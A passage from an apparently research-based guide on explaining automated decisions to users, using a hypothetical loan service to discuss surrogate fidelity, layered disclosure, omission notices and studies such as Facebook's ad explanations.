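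In the loan service, the income figure alone is not a cut, because other information reaches the decision by other paths. A cut after the document reader would show the income as the program read it, the debts, the payment history and whether there was a fraud alert. A cut just before the decision would show only the score and the alert. The second is shorter, but it would not help the 180 people whose income the service misread. The definition allows both, and it even allows a cut right after the inputs, which would give a patient their entire medical record as the explanation, so the writer still has to find a cut that people can understand.

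Jia and colleagues point out that the values may not match their labels. "Abdominal pain" is A's prediction from the records, and it can be wrong. They still call the explanation sound, because for them soundness means that the values determine the result. By the definition in the Kulesza papers, "Your risk is higher because you have abdominal pain" is unsound if the patient has no pain. "The program recorded abdominal pain" is true either way, and the patient can see from it what to correct.

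A cut also doesn't show how the later component uses the values. Model B may be as hard to understand as model A, so the patient can't tell whether B gave the pain more weight than the lab results or didn't use it at all. And the explanation has to show the real values. If A sends B a 51% probability of abdominal pain and the screen shows "yes", B's output may be very different for this patient than for one with a probability of 99%, but both patients would see the same explanation.

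### When a surrogate agrees for the wrong reasons

Many systems have no readable values to show, which is one reason developers use surrogates. To test a surrogate, they run it and the real model on the same cases and count how often the results match. Gilpin and colleagues see this as an advantage, because developers can measure how much agreement they lose by simplifying a surrogate. Sullivan cites tests in which the best method reached only about 85% agreement.

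The percentage depends heavily on which cases the test includes. Suppose last month's 1,000 refusals came from 10,000 loan applications. A surrogate that approves everyone agrees with the service 90% of the time, yet it is wrong about every refusal. The rule "refuse anyone who scores below 600" omits the fraud filter entirely but still agrees 98.8% of the time, because the filter refused only 120 people. Since the letters explain refusals, the service should measure agreement on refusals alone, where the first surrogate scores 0% and the second 88%.

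Even a surrogate that matches every result can give the wrong reasons, because one piece of data can stand in for another. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use to estimate whether someone will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a simple surrogate of COMPAS that depended on race, and concluded that COMPAS did too. But race correlates with age and criminal history in the data, so a surrogate can predict much of what COMPAS does from race even if COMPAS never uses it. Rudin thinks it entirely possible that COMPAS doesn't depend on race beyond those correlations. Its effects could still be unfair, but fixing them would require knowing which data caused them.

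An inaccurate explanation can also hide a real bias. *How do I fool you?* (Lakkaraju and Bastani, 2019) showed in a study with domain experts that misleading explanations can lead people to trust a problematic model. It also warned that an explanation can agree closely with a model's predictions without revealing the model's biases. Explanations can deceive even when nobody intends them to. *When Explanations Deceive* (Tekkesinoglu, 2026) traces deceptive explanations to technical limitations, human biases and organisations' priorities as well as to malice.

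### The dispute over inexact explanations

Rudin argues that explanations of complex models "must be wrong", because an explanation that matched the model completely would itself be the model, and nobody would need the original. If an explanation is wrong in 10% of cases, people who can't tell whether their own case is one of them have no good reason to trust the explanation or the model. Rudin concludes that high-stakes decisions should use interpretable models, which are simple enough for people to follow directly. One such model predicts new arrests with three short rules about age, sex and past offences, and is as accurate as COMPAS, which needs over 130 pieces of information. If staff mistype 1% of those entries, well over half of all COMPAS assessments will contain a mistake.

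This is a strong argument against surrogates, since Rudin defines an explanation as a separate model that imitates most of the original's behaviour. The argument is much weaker against explanations that only leave things out. "Your low income reduced your score" omits most of the risk model but can still be entirely true, and the service can check it by rerunning the model with a higher income.

Sullivan objects that science uses false simplifications, called idealizations, all the time. The ideal gas law treats the particles of a gas as if they did not interact. They do, but at low pressure and high temperature this hardly affects the relation between pressure, volume and temperature, so the falsehood helps people see what matters. By contrast, a Dutch model of nitrogen pollution assumed that nitrogen from roads spread only 5 km, while nitrogen from farms travelled much further. This assumption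 made the calculations easier but put too much of the blame on farms, and the modellers later dropped it.

To tell legitimate idealizations from deceptive ones, Sullivan proposes checking four things:

- *Purpose*: what the explanation is for, and whether the simplification suits that purpose.
- *Practice*: what kind of simplification it is, and what justifies it.
- *Ideals and rules*: what the simplification should preserve, and whether it passes a test of this.
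- *Presentation*: whether users understand the purpose of the explanation and its limits.

For the third check, suppose the explanation should distort only what makes no difference to the decision. One test is to remove the data that the explanation treats as irrelevant and check that the real model b still makes the same decision. If X is all the data and Y is any part that the explanation treats as irrelevant, then b(X − Y) should equal b(X). A surrogate that cites only race would fail if removing age and criminal history changed the prediction. This test is better than requiring the surrogate e to match the real model on every input, or e(x) = b(x) for all x, because ProPublica's kind of surrogate could pass that test while citing the wrong data. It is similar to a replacement test, but it replaces pieces of data instead of a component's output.

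The first check matters when a letter gives advice. If age counted most against an applicant, "You could pass by paying off €2,000 of debt" may be good advice, but it hides the main reason for the refusal. Sullivan considers such omissions legitimate only if the letter makes clear that it is giving advice, not explaining the decision.

Sullivan and Rudin disagree less in practice than their conclusions suggest. Sullivan finds that the leading methods, including LIME (which fits a simple surrogate around a single case) and SHAP (which uses Shapley values), often fail these checks. But Sullivan knew of no experiment that had run the removal test, so this finding rests on indirect evidence. For example, researchers have made both methods hide the most important piece of data.

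Besold and Uckelman (2018), in *The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations*, propose a weaker standard, under which an explanation has to be "sufficiently truthful", sufficiently accurate, effective at communicating, and satisfying to the person who asked. They point out that older models of the atom explained much despite being wrong, whereas the story that Zeus causes thunder is too far from the truth to be a good explanation. But they do not say how much truth is enough. Satisfaction is also a poor safeguard, since participants in the music experiment could not tell which explanations were complete.

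Some recent replies defend inexact explanations by their results. *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI* (Hatherley, Munch and Bjerring, 2025) notes that human experts' explanations often don't match how they reached their judgments either. It cites a study in which radiologists working with an AI identified lung lesions 4.7 percentage points more accurately when the system highlighted the regions of the X-ray that influenced it. That is good evidence for highlighting in radiology, but radiologists can examine the X-ray themselves and overrule the AI. Loan applicants can't inspect the risk model, so they have less protection against a wrong explanation. The paper also concedes that an insincere justification is a poor guide to action. For example, if a manager blames the budget for rejecting a proposal but has another motive, finding the money won't help.

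Other recent work supports Rudin. *Beyond Post-hoc Explanation* (2026) argues that tiny changes to a case can produce very different explanations even when the prediction stays the same, and considers this an unavoidable result of replacing a complex model with a simpler one. Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) go further in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?*, with a proof they revised in November 2026. They show that, for several common methods, the explanation of one decision allows someone to conclude nothing with certainty about other cases unless they know that the model is fairly simple.

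An explanation can be true of one decision without revealing anything about others. Suppose a letter says that an applicant would have passed with an income of €2,700. A complex enough model could approve €2,700 and refuse €2,750, so the applicant might reach €2,750 and fail again. Günther and colleagues prove that even a large number of such explanations doesn't solve the problem, but that information about the model's simplicity or stability can. The lender could add, if true, "With everything else unchanged, a higher income never lowers your score." Günther and colleagues' proof concerns only what can be known for certain, so explanations may still make some conclusions more probable.

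A true explanation of a model can still mislead people about the world. Oh and Jin (2026), in *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models*, argue that even a perfect explanation of a perfectly accurate model doesn't show that the world works the way the model does. They are writing about science, but the loan service could mislead applicants in the same way. "Your recent change of address lowered your score" may be true of the model, but the service would need separate evidence to claim that moving house makes people less likely to repay.

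*Leveraging Mental Models for Human-Centered Explanations*, a 2026 study of software that identifies fake reviews, also warns that explanations that stick closely to the model can be impossible to use, while friendlier ones may have little to do with what the model did. The risk of an unusable explanation is a reason to simplify, but readers should be told about the simplification. Gilpin and colleagues call it fundamentally unethical to use a simplified description to increase trust if users can't understand its limitations. For a letter that someone may act on or contest, this favours leaving out or grouping parts of the system rather than using a surrogate, and presenting any surrogate that is used as a pattern.

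### Simplifying the system instead

Rudin's alternative is to make the system simple enough to explain as it is. EluciDebug, the email program that started with ten words because 50 worked no better, takes this approach. To choose between two folders, it multiplies odds. Suppose the baseball folder holds twice as many messages as the hockey folder, which gives odds of 2 to 1 for baseball. If a new message contains "stanley", and that word is six times as common in hockey messages, the odds become 3 to 1 for hockey, so the program is 75% certain. In symbols, the probability of folder c for message d is

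Pr(c|d) = Pr(c) × Π Pr(wₙ|c)^fₙ / Pr(d)

Pr(c) is the folder's share of all messages, Pr(wₙ|c) is how common word n is in that folder, and fₙ is how often the word occurs in the message. Pr(d) only scales the results so that they add up to 1. EluciDebug shows folder sizes as bars and sizes each word according to its odds, then shows how the two combine.

Kulesza and colleagues tested it with 77 people who had taken at most an introductory programming course. Forty used the full program, which showed them the explanations and let them add, remove or reweight words. The other 37 could only correct the program by putting messages in the right folder. Everyone started with ten sorted messages and 1,185 unsorted ones, and had 30 minutes to make the predictions as accurate as possible.

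The group with explanations scored 15.8 points out of 24 on a test of how the program worked, 52% more than the other group's 10.4, and did not report a higher workload. But they also had a chart of important words during the test, which must have helped with the questions about words. The program was simple enough to show in full, yet most people in both groups got no questions right about the effect of folder size, which was half of the mechanism. The group with explanations averaged only 1.8 points out of 8 on those questions, not significantly more than the other group's 0.6.

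Accuracy depended on how many words the program used. The researchers measured accuracy with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and combines the share of messages in a folder that belong there with the share of messages belonging there that the program found.

| Group | With the limited word list | With all words |
|---|---|---|
| Explanations and word controls | 0.85 | 0.87 |
| Sorting messages only | 0.77 | 0.94 |

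With the limited word list, the group with explanations did better. Its members had changed the list substantially, adding 34.5 words and removing 8.2 on average. When the researchers recalculated the results using every word in the sorted messages, the group without explanations did better, largely because its members had sorted 182 messages each, compared with 47 in the group with explanations. When both groups had made the same number of corrections, the group without explanations never did better. Still, its sorted messages gave a score of 0.77 with ten words and 0.94 with all of them. Ten words were as good as 50 in the original test, but much worse than all the words once people had supplied enough examples.

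The loss of accuracy can be much smaller. Jia and colleagues reduced a real model for predicting pancreatic cancer from 5,427 inputs to 83. Given one patient who was later diagnosed and one who was not, the full model ranked the diagnosed patient as higher risk 83.4% of the time, and the reduced model did so 82.6% of the time. Many of the remaining inputs were known risk factors, such as diabetes and smoking. Jia and colleagues report that this gave clinicians more confidence in the model, but they give no measurements of that confidence. Most patients still could not make sense of a neural network with 83 inputs.

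The loan service could probably simplify its risk model, because Rudin finds that simple models often do as well as complex ones on structured data such as incomes and debts. The service could then explain exactly how it calculated the score, but not how the document reader recognised the digits, because reading a photographed payslip is harder to do with a simple model.

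## Letting users open more detail

The loan service's letter has room for only a few sentences, but some applicants will want to know how the service calculated their score or how a program reads payslips. A layered explanation starts with a short text and lets the user open more detail, so the writer can leave detail out of the first layer without withholding it from those who want it. The tutoring applet's designers relied on layering, but *Toward Personalized XAI* (2019), a preprint of the expanded 2021 paper on the applet, calls dividing its three components into levels of detail "extremely challenging".

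When researchers ask, people tend to like the option of opening more detail. *Towards Gaze-Informed AI Disclosure Interfaces* (2026) tested notices telling readers that AI had helped produce a news article, and 15 participants suggested a short notice with more detail on demand. In *Understanding U.S. Users' Security and Privacy Transparency Needs for Consumer-Facing Generative AI* (2026), 8 of 20 participants wanted interactive formats, for example to look up details, but all 20 also wanted some information in a fixed format.

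### Does layering make detail easier to take in?

In *Designing Effective Training Dataset Explanations*, Anik and Bunt (2026) tested progressive disclosure, which means revealing information only when the user asks for it. The study's 32 participants used explanations of an AI system's training data to assess the system's advantages and disadvantages. The researchers wrote a summary and a detailed version of the explanations, and presented each with or without progressive disclosure.

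The detailed version increased people's trust in the system and their sense of understanding it. People preferred this version even though it took more mental effort, which they rated at a moderate 3.5 on average on a seven-point scale. Progressive disclosure did not reliably reduce that effort. It made people feel they had learned more, but had no meaningful effect on their trust or sense of understanding.

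With 32 participants, the study could easily have missed a modest reduction in effort. The task may also have hidden one, because layering saves effort mainly by letting people skip details, and people who have to assess a system have a reason to open everything.

The benefits of detail are also less certain than they look. The same researchers warn in a companion paper, *Advancing Pitfall-Aware Explanation Design for Human-Centered AI* (2026), that people may have become more confident without understanding more. They tried to measure understanding by checking whether participants' criticisms of the system were accurate, but people drew different, defensible conclusions from the same information.

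*How Much Detail Should a Training Data Explanation Include?* (2026), a portfolio page about the study, reports that progressive disclosure kept the detailed version about as easy to read as the summaries, and that people preferred the summaries. The published abstract contradicts both claims, so the study is not evidence that progressive disclosure removes the extra effort of reading more detail.

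### What the first layer must contain

Many people will read only the first layer, so it has to be true on its own and prevent the most likely false guesses about what it leaves out. *Progressive Disclosure* (Springer and Whittaker, 2018) shows how people fill such gaps. The program it studied, the E-meter, rated how positive or negative a piece of writing was by adding up the weights of up to 600 different words. One version showed only the overall rating on a gauge, while the other also coloured each word by its weight.

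Seventy-four people used both versions, which ran on the same model. The model looked only at individual words. Beforehand, participants expected the version with coloured words to be more accurate, but afterwards exactly half preferred the gauge alone. About a quarter of those who preferred the gauge mistakenly said that version took the context of their writing into account.

A sentence like "This rating adds up the weights of individual words" might have prevented that mistake. Springer and Whittaker propose a design that includes a similar sentence, but users would first see only the rating. Pressing a button labeled "How was this rating calculated?" would show the sentence, and pressing again would show the few words that counted most. Further presses would show more words, then details about the data or the model. Springer and Whittaker did not test this design.

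They favour starting with so little detail partly because it hides possible errors while people form a simple idea of how the program works. That may make the program more pleasant to use, but its ratings were off by about 16 points out of 100 on average, and anyone relying on a rating needs to know that from the start.

Lower layers can also seem to contradict the first. In a second study with 12 students, four thought the coloured words didn't fit the gauge. One saw more green words than red ones, yet the gauge was slightly negative. These students assumed every word counted equally, when a single strongly negative word could outweigh several mildly positive ones. A refused loan applicant could be as puzzled by a list with five points in their favour and two against. The first layer should therefore explain how it connects to the next one, with a sentence such as "Some of these points count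 much more than others."

The order of the sentences matters too. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025), which proposes design principles for explanations, reports an observation that users "often skip long texts and only read the first sentence". The loan letter should therefore start with the sentence that gives the income figure, since it's the most likely to reveal a mistake.

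UX Tigers, a website about interface design, suggests checking whether first-time users can complete their main task without opening more detail. For the loan letter, the task would be to notice a misread income and find out where to report it.

### Components or questions

A writer can organise the lower layers by component or by question. The loan service could use the headings "Document reader", "Risk model" and "Fraud filter". These would suit an employee who handles appeals, but an applicant with a misread payslip might not know which one to open. Questions such as "Is this income wrong?" and "Why was my score low?" are easier to choose between. The applet's designers tried several layouts and found that three tabs, each with a question as its title, were the easiest to use. Each tab made sense on its own, so students could start with any of them.

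When the headings are questions, the writer should also compare the finished layers with the graph of the system to check that every missing component was left out on purpose.

*Better Together?* (2024) used levels of increasing detail and difficulty. It notes that deciding which information belongs at each level is subjective, and that the structure should not obscure essential information. Sorting by difficulty makes it more likely that essential information will be obscured, because users may need a fact that is hard to explain.

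### Showing the first page unasked

An explanation that opens only when people press a button may not reach those who would benefit most. In the earlier applet study, students with a low need for cognition, who are less inclined towards demanding mental work, spent less time looking at the explanations. Students low in conscientiousness tended to learn more when explanations were available. In their 2024 follow-up, Bahel and colleagues therefore recruited students who scored low on both traits.

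For 20 of the 36 students analysed, the first page of the explanation opened automatically with each hint. If these students tried to close the explanation within 27 seconds, they saw a message encouraging them to keep reading. The other 16 had to press a button to see the first page, as before. Both groups had access to the same six pages, so the study tested how to deliver an explanation rather than what to include in it.

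Fourteen of the 20 students in one group (70%) went past the first page, compared with 3 of the 16 in the other (19%). The group that got the first page automatically looked at the explanations for an average of 34 seconds per hint, compared with 7 seconds in the other group. It also achieved 70% of its possible improvement on the test about the algorithm, compared with 20% in the other group. Its members felt they better understood why the program gave hints.

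The difference in learning had an effect size of 2.88 (Cohen's *d*, the difference in averages divided by the typical spread of scores), and researchers usually call 0.8 large. If scores follow a bell curve, a random student from the first group would outscore a random student from the second about 98% of the time. It's hard to believe that explaining hints helps students learn an algorithm that much better.

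Part of the gap may come from an unusually weak control group. In the earlier study, students with no explanations achieved 45% of their possible improvement, more than twice as much as this control group. The selected students may have been slower learners, but with so few people, chance could also have lowered the control group's result. The researchers also changed the size and colour of the hint text to make it more prominent for the group that got the first page automatically. The hints themselves help students learn, so some of the benefit may have come from students noticing them more.

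Bahel and colleagues also found that students who looked at the explanations longer tended to learn more. But they calculated this correlation across both groups combined. One group both looked longer and learned more, so the correlation could appear even if looking longer had no effect on any student's learning. The two control students who spent by far the longest on the later pages learned very little.

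Students who got the automatic page tended to rate the explanations as more distracting and confusing than control students did, probably because the window covered part of the problem they were working on. The differences were not statistically significant, and the comparison was unfair to the automatic page because the only control students who rated the explanations were the seven who had chosen to open them.

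The box that encouraged students to keep reading seems to have had little effect. Ten students saw it, and seven closed the explanation anyway. Four of those seven had already spent more than 27 seconds with the explanations.

Students' attention to the automatic page also faded quickly. They mostly looked at it for 5 to 40 seconds the first three times, but for 5 seconds or less after that. Bahel and colleagues suggest switching to a button once a student's attention declines. Springer and Whittaker's longer paper on the E-meter similarly found that people are more likely to consult explanations while they are still working out how a system works. A program that people use repeatedly could therefore show its explanation automatically at first and later only on request. Most people will get a loan refusal only once or twice, so the letter should always include the first layer of the explanation.

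### How far down a fact can lie

Readers drop out with each extra step. In the control group of the 2024 study, 7 of the 16 students opened the first page, and only 3 of those 7 went any further. In the earlier applet study, nobody reached the page that took the most steps to open. Readers may also miss an explanation without choosing to skip it. Three of the nine control students who never opened one hadn't noticed the button.

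How the option to see more detail is presented can matter as much as how many layers down it is. In *Effects of interactivity and presentation on review-based explanations for recommendations* (2021), 48% of the people who had several ways to see more used at least one of them. When the explanation was a table, 56% opened the details of what reviewers had reported, compared with only 4% when it was a text. A link in the middle of a paragraph may therefore do little to get users to open more detail.

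Anything a user may need in order to act or complain should be at most one click away, behind a heading that clearly describes it. A few headings side by side work better for this than a chain of "more" buttons. General background, such as how document readers work, can take more clicks to reach.

Lower layers also have technical requirements. In *X-SYS*, a design for software that produces interactive explanations, Labarta, Hoang and colleagues (2026) cite research showing that a delay of more than about one second interrupts people's thinking. They also want developers to be able to trace each explanation to the model version behind it. Suppose the loan service refuses someone on Monday and updates its risk model on Tuesday. If the applicant opens the details on Wednesday and the page uses the new model, the explanation could be false about Monday's refusal even though every sentence is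 true of the current system.

### Facts that nobody opens

The main objection to layering is that detail doesn't inform people who never open it. McDonald, Reeder and colleagues, in *A Comparative Study of Online Privacy Policies and Formats*, found good evidence for this in 2008. They gave 749 internet users a company's privacy policy and asked them questions about it. Some people got the full text, and others got a layered version with a one-screen summary that linked to the full text. (A third format, a standardised report, had no hidden layers in the study, because earlier tests had shown that people rarely expanded them.)

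One question was whether the company's website used cookies, small files that a site stores on a visitor's computer. The correct answer was always yes. Layered versions existed for three of the companies:

| Company | Correct with the full text | Correct with the layered version |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 96% | 86% |
| IBM | 86% | 69% |
| O'Reilly | 100% | 80% |

IBM's summary mentioned cookies only in passing: "You may also turn off cookies in your browser". Readers had to infer the answer or open the full policy, and few seem to have opened it. These participants knew what they were looking for and could reach it with one click. A loan applicant who doesn't suspect that the system misread their payslip is even less likely to open more detail.

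McDonald and colleagues found that layered policies reduced accuracy on topics that were missing from the short layer. Layering did not reduce accuracy on every question, though. When asked whether they could use a link to remove themselves from O'Reilly's marketing emails, 92% of people answered correctly with the layered version of the policy and 93% with the full text. They took 2.2 minutes on average with the layered version and 3.4 minutes with the full text.

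This is a strong objection to putting essential facts in a lower layer, but not to having lower layers. Adding detail beneath a short text takes nothing away from people who read only that text. The harm comes when writers remove something from the first layer because it is still available in a lower one. One long text would avoid that temptation, and it worked better for the cookie question. But the participants had a reason to search the text, and McDonald and colleagues point out that few people outside a study even skim privacy policies.

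Lower layers can also make it easier to be open about gaps. In *Explanation Navigator* (2026), people rated one type of explanation as less detailed when it came with a statement of what it did and did not cover. The ratings recovered when further information was added to that statement. A writer who admits that something is missing should therefore offer it in the same place if possible.

To decide where a fact belongs, the writer can imagine a user who opens nothing. If that user would believe something false about their own case, or miss something they could do about it, the fact belongs in the first layer. If the fact only answers a question that the first layer is likely to raise, it can go one step down. Everything else can go deeper. For the loan service, this gives:

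| Fact | Where it belongs | What happens if nobody opens it |
|---|---|---|
| The income that the program read | First layer | 180 people don't find out about the mistake |
| How to ask a person to review the decision | First layer | People with good grounds for a complaint may not make one |
| A refusal by the fraud filter | First layer for the 120 people it refused | They try to improve a score that had already passed |
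| How much debts and payment history counted | One step down | They still know that income counted most |
| How the program recognises digits | Further down | They can still check the income figure |

If the first layer gets too long, the writer can leave out anything that doesn't apply to the user according to the system's records, such as instructions for challenging a fraud alert.

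## Telling users that something is missing

Suppose the loan service writes to an applicant, "Your score was 540, and you needed 600. Your income counted most against you." Both sentences are true, but they leave out the applicant's payment history, which also lowered the score. Some applicants will assume that only their income counted. Others will realise that something else counted too, and guess that it was their age or neighbourhood. An omission notice, which tells users that the explanation leaves something out, can prevent the first mistake. Preventing the second requires a more specific notice than most companies write.

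### Why gaps are hard to notice

People learn from what a helpful person chooses to show them. If a teacher demonstrates one function of a new toy, preschoolers tend to infer that the toy has no others, because a good teacher would have shown them. In *Sins of omission* (Gweon, Pelton and colleagues, 2014), six- and seven-year-olds who knew what a toy could do rated a teacher who demonstrated one of its functions. They gave lower ratings if the toy had other functions, although the demonstration was the same. The study also found that when children had reason to doubt a teacher, they made up for the missing information by exploring more for themselves.

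Refused loan applicants usually can't hold an omission against the service, because they don't know what it left out, and they can't explore the risk model. They may also trust a lender less than a child trusts a teacher. That could make them slower to assume the letter is complete, but quicker to fill in what's missing with their own suspicions.

Adults seem to judge an explanation's completeness partly by how its causes and effects are linked. *How people detect incomplete explanations* (Korman and Khemlani, 2018) proposes that an explanation feels complete if people can picture it as a single sequence of events. In two experiments with about 50 people each, participants rated explanations of invented things, such as a factory device, from 1 (definitely incomplete) to 5 (definitely complete). In the second experiment, chains in which A causes B and B causes C averaged 3.26, explanations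 in which A and B each cause C averaged 2.83, and those in which A causes both B and C averaged 2.64. People also noticed when an explanation left out the step between cause and result. In the first experiment, "A causes C" averaged 2.71, compared with 3.56 for a two-step chain.

This is awkward for anyone explaining a system with several components. "Your payslip showed a low income, and the low income gave you a low score" is a chain. If the service adds that a separate fraud check can also refuse applications, the explanation covers more of the system but may feel less complete, because a refusal now has two possible causes. The differences in ratings were modest, and a letter about a real loan may work differently from a story about a Zindo. Still, a writer shouldn't expect readers to notice that a smooth chain leaves out a component.

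People find gaps more easily in explanations they write themselves. Wilson and Marsh (2023), in *Perceptions of Explanation Completeness Help Decrease Knowledge Overestimation*, asked 51 students how well they understood everyday devices, such as zippers and piano keys. The students then wrote step-by-step explanations of five devices and rated their understanding again. Their average rating fell from 4.23 to 3.54 on a seven-point scale. Ratings fell further when students felt they had left out big, important parts, but feeling they had left out small details made no significant difference. Someone reading a letter hasn't had to write the explanation, so they are less likely to notice what is missing.

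### Reading too much into a true explanation

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, measured how often people draw conclusions that an explanation doesn't support. They recruited 200 people in the UK, 79% of whom had little or no knowledge of machine-learning algorithms. In the scenario, a home health system used measurements such as glucose and body mass index (BMI) to predict whether someone had a high risk of a chronic disease. About half of the participants saw explanations of a decision tree, and the others saw explanations of a logistic regression, a model that adds up weighted measurements. Both models are simple enough to explain exactly, so unsound explanations could not have misled anyone.

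Everyone saw four types of explanation:

- *Model architecture*: the model itself, as a tree diagram or as an equation with a table of weights.
- *Decision surface*: a chart of how one person's prediction would change if two measurements changed and the rest stayed the same.
- *Counterfactual*: the smallest change in one person's measurements that would lead to a better prediction.
- *Feature importance*: a bar chart of how much the model relies on each measurement overall.

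Participants judged two statements about each explanation as "true", "false" or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation gave enough information to judge only one of them, so the right answer for the other was always "cannot infer". For example, the bar chart shows how important BMI and insulin are, but not whether raising them would raise the predicted risk. The decision surface shows how changing BMI and glucose affects the prediction, but not whether they are the two most influential of the seven measurements.

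| Explanation | Correct about what it conveyed | Correct about what it did not convey |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | About 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | About 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Model architecture | 50% | About 27% |

The three approximate figures are estimated from the paper's regression coefficients. Random guessing among three answers would be right a third of the time, so participants did better than guessing only with the counterfactual on statements that went beyond the explanation. "Cannot infer" was the right answer to four of the eight questions, but participants chose it less than twice on average. Those who did well on the questions that the explanations did answer were not significantly better at recognising what was missing.

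Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. When the explanation gave enough information to judge the statement, people who answered correctly were more confident than those who answered incorrectly. When it didn't give enough information, people who answered incorrectly were more confident than those who answered correctly for two explanation types, feature importance and model architecture. There was no significant difference for the other two types.

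Xuan and colleagues' results only partly support their conclusion that explanations that are easier to understand are also more misleading. People recognised the limits of counterfactuals significantly more often than those of any other type of explanation. But they found model architecture hard to understand, and they did not recognise its limits significantly more often than those of the two easy types. The study also tested each type with different statements, which may account for some of the differences.

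The low scores may also exaggerate how badly people misread the explanations. Many people know that a high BMI is associated with diabetes, so some who answered "true" may have relied on general knowledge rather than the bar chart. Others may have avoided "cannot infer" because it felt like giving up. But loan applicants also have beliefs about how banks work, and will probably use them to fill gaps in a letter.

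The study used single models, so the missing information was always about measurements and never about an entire component. It also didn't test whether a notice would have helped.

### Supplying the missing piece

A notice can't list everything that an explanation leaves out, and readers may not know how to apply the limits it describes. For these reasons, *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* (Xuan, Sokol and colleagues, 2025) proposes pairing explanations so that each covers a gap in the other.

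In their example, a model predicts someone's risk of a heart attack. One explanation shows that cholesterol contributed most to the prediction, so the person may believe that lowering cholesterol alone would be enough. A counterfactual shows that slightly lower blood pressure combined with more exercise would change the prediction, which by itself could suggest that those two factors matter most. Someone who sees both explanations is less likely to make either mistake.

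To find a pair, the writer lists what the main explanation conveys and what people are likely to infer from it wrongly. The writer then looks for a second explanation that meets four criteria:

- *Novelty*: it adds something that the main explanation doesn't convey.
- *Granularity*: it gives a broader or more detailed view.
- *Non-redundancy*: it repeats little.
- *Coherency*: it shares enough context for people to connect the two.

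The proposal expresses the balance between repetition and connection with a formula:

IG(Y, X) = H(Y) − I(X; Y)

X is the main explanation and Y is the second one. H(Y) is the amount of intelligible information in Y, I(X; Y) is the amount that X and Y share, and IG(Y, X) is the amount that Y adds. If Y conveys five facts and X already contains one of them, Y adds four. If X and Y shared nothing, Y would add all five, but readers might not see how the two fit together. The best pair therefore has a small overlap.

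The proposal lists factors that affect the amount of intelligible information, such as length and the number of features, but gives no procedure for calculating it. The formula is therefore more useful for thinking about pairs than for calculation. The criteria still rule out some plausible pairs. For instance, a counterfactual and an overall ranking of features fail on coherency because the counterfactual is about a single person, while the ranking is about the model's general behaviour.

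Xuan and colleagues left testing the proposal on users to future work. Some of the same researchers have since found that adding a second explanation may not be enough. For *Explanation Navigator*, they interviewed nine people about explanations of a model that scored applications for a higher credit card limit. When an explanation lacked information that participants wanted, they often inferred it from assumptions about how the explanation worked. For example, some judged a feature's importance from the characteristics of a curve showing how the score would change with that feature. Giving people more explanations, through a dashboard or a chatbot, did not reliably correct such mistakes.

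The researchers then built a chat system that responds when a user's question goes beyond the current explanation. It points out the limit, explains why the conclusion doesn't follow from that explanation, and offers another one that answers the question. In an online study with 316 people, the system made participants significantly better at recognising unsupported conclusions, for both types of explanation tested. This suggests that people need both the missing information and a notice that the first explanation didn't contain it.

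The result may not apply to a printed letter, which is written before anyone knows what the reader will misunderstand. Telling people that a conclusion doesn't follow also makes a question about that conclusion easier to answer, so better answers don't necessarily mean that they would notice the next gap by themselves.

The loan service can already apply pairing to its components. It can show the income figure from the document reader next to the explanation of the score, so that applicants can check the part most likely to mislead them. It has to keep the fraud filter's rules secret, so it needs a notice for those instead.

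### Facebook's "other reasons"

Facebook began adding a "Why am I seeing this?" button to its ads years ago, and the explanations it opened usually included a notice that something was missing. Andreou, Venkatadri and colleagues bought ads themselves to check these explanations against the facts in *Investigating Ad Transparency Mechanisms in Social Media* (2018).

Three processes determined who saw an ad. Facebook inferred users' attributes from data such as their activity, each advertiser chose the attributes of the people it wanted to reach, and an auction matched ads to users. The button explained only the advertiser's choices. A separate page listed many of the attributes Facebook had inferred, but nothing explained the auction to users.

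A typical ad explanation gave one reason, such as an interest in electronic music. A second part began, "There may be other reasons you're seeing this ad", and mentioned an age range and a location. About three quarters of the explanations had both parts.

Andreou and colleagues used a browser extension to collect the ad explanations Facebook showed to 35 volunteers, then ran ad campaigns aimed at these people. Since they had chosen the targeting attributes, they knew what a complete explanation would contain. In 79 campaigns, they selected two or three attributes, but the explanations never named more than one. If the attributes were of the same type, the explanation named the most common. When an ad was for people interested in both video games (915 million users) and photography (659 million), the explanation named only video games. Andreou and colleagues point out that advertisers could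 exploit this to hide a sensitive attribute by adding one that almost everybody has, such as using Facebook on a mobile device.

The notice was true, and a careful reader would have understood that video games might not be the only reason. But nothing in it suggested that the unnamed reason was more revealing. A company can also leave users with a false belief without making a false statement. In 65 campaigns, the researchers selected no location, yet every explanation suggested that they might want to reach people near the volunteer's current location. Andreou and colleagues classify these explanations as misleading, not incorrect, because the text only said that location *may* have been a reason.

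Meta, Facebook's parent company, has since expanded the explanations. According to *Increasing Our Ads Transparency* (Pavón, 2023), they now also include a summary of how people's activity on and off Meta's services may inform the machine-learning models that select ads. Cai, Shenoy and Gupta, who work at Meta, say this is difficult because the models use extremely complex data and make connections that aren't intuitive.

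Advertisers have begun to leave more of the targeting to Meta's AI. *Why am I Still Seeing This* (Castleman and Korolova, 2024) collected 3,868 ads and their explanations from 201 Facebook users. Among the explanations of ads for local services or events, 67% listed only generic criteria, such as being an adult in the United States, where one would expect a particular area or something the user had done. The old wording was still true, but if Meta's AI chose these users, that wording explained much less than before, because it barely covered the component that made the choice.

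Castleman and Korolova could not confirm that AI targeting was the cause. They also seem to have classified only the advertiser's criteria, so the figure may not reflect the information in the newer section on activity.

In June 2026, Meta began adding a page called "About this ad", according to an update to *Expanding GenAI Transparency for Meta's Ads Products* (Pavón, 2025). The page labels ads made with AI and will show information such as who paid for an ad. This information is useful, but it doesn't tell users why the system showed them the ad.

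*The EU Digital Services Act* (2025) explains that platforms in the EU must now disclose the main parameters behind each ad. But *Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) criticises the official audits of ads that might use sensitive data because they overlook how users interpret ads in practice. An auditor who only compares an explanation with the advertiser's settings would not discover that users misunderstand it.

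### When a notice is due

Nobody can list everything an explanation omits, so a writer needs a rule for choosing which omissions to mention. A writer should mention an omission if it could change what the user believes about their case, what they do next, or whether they contest the result. Mentioning any other omission takes up the user's time without helping them.

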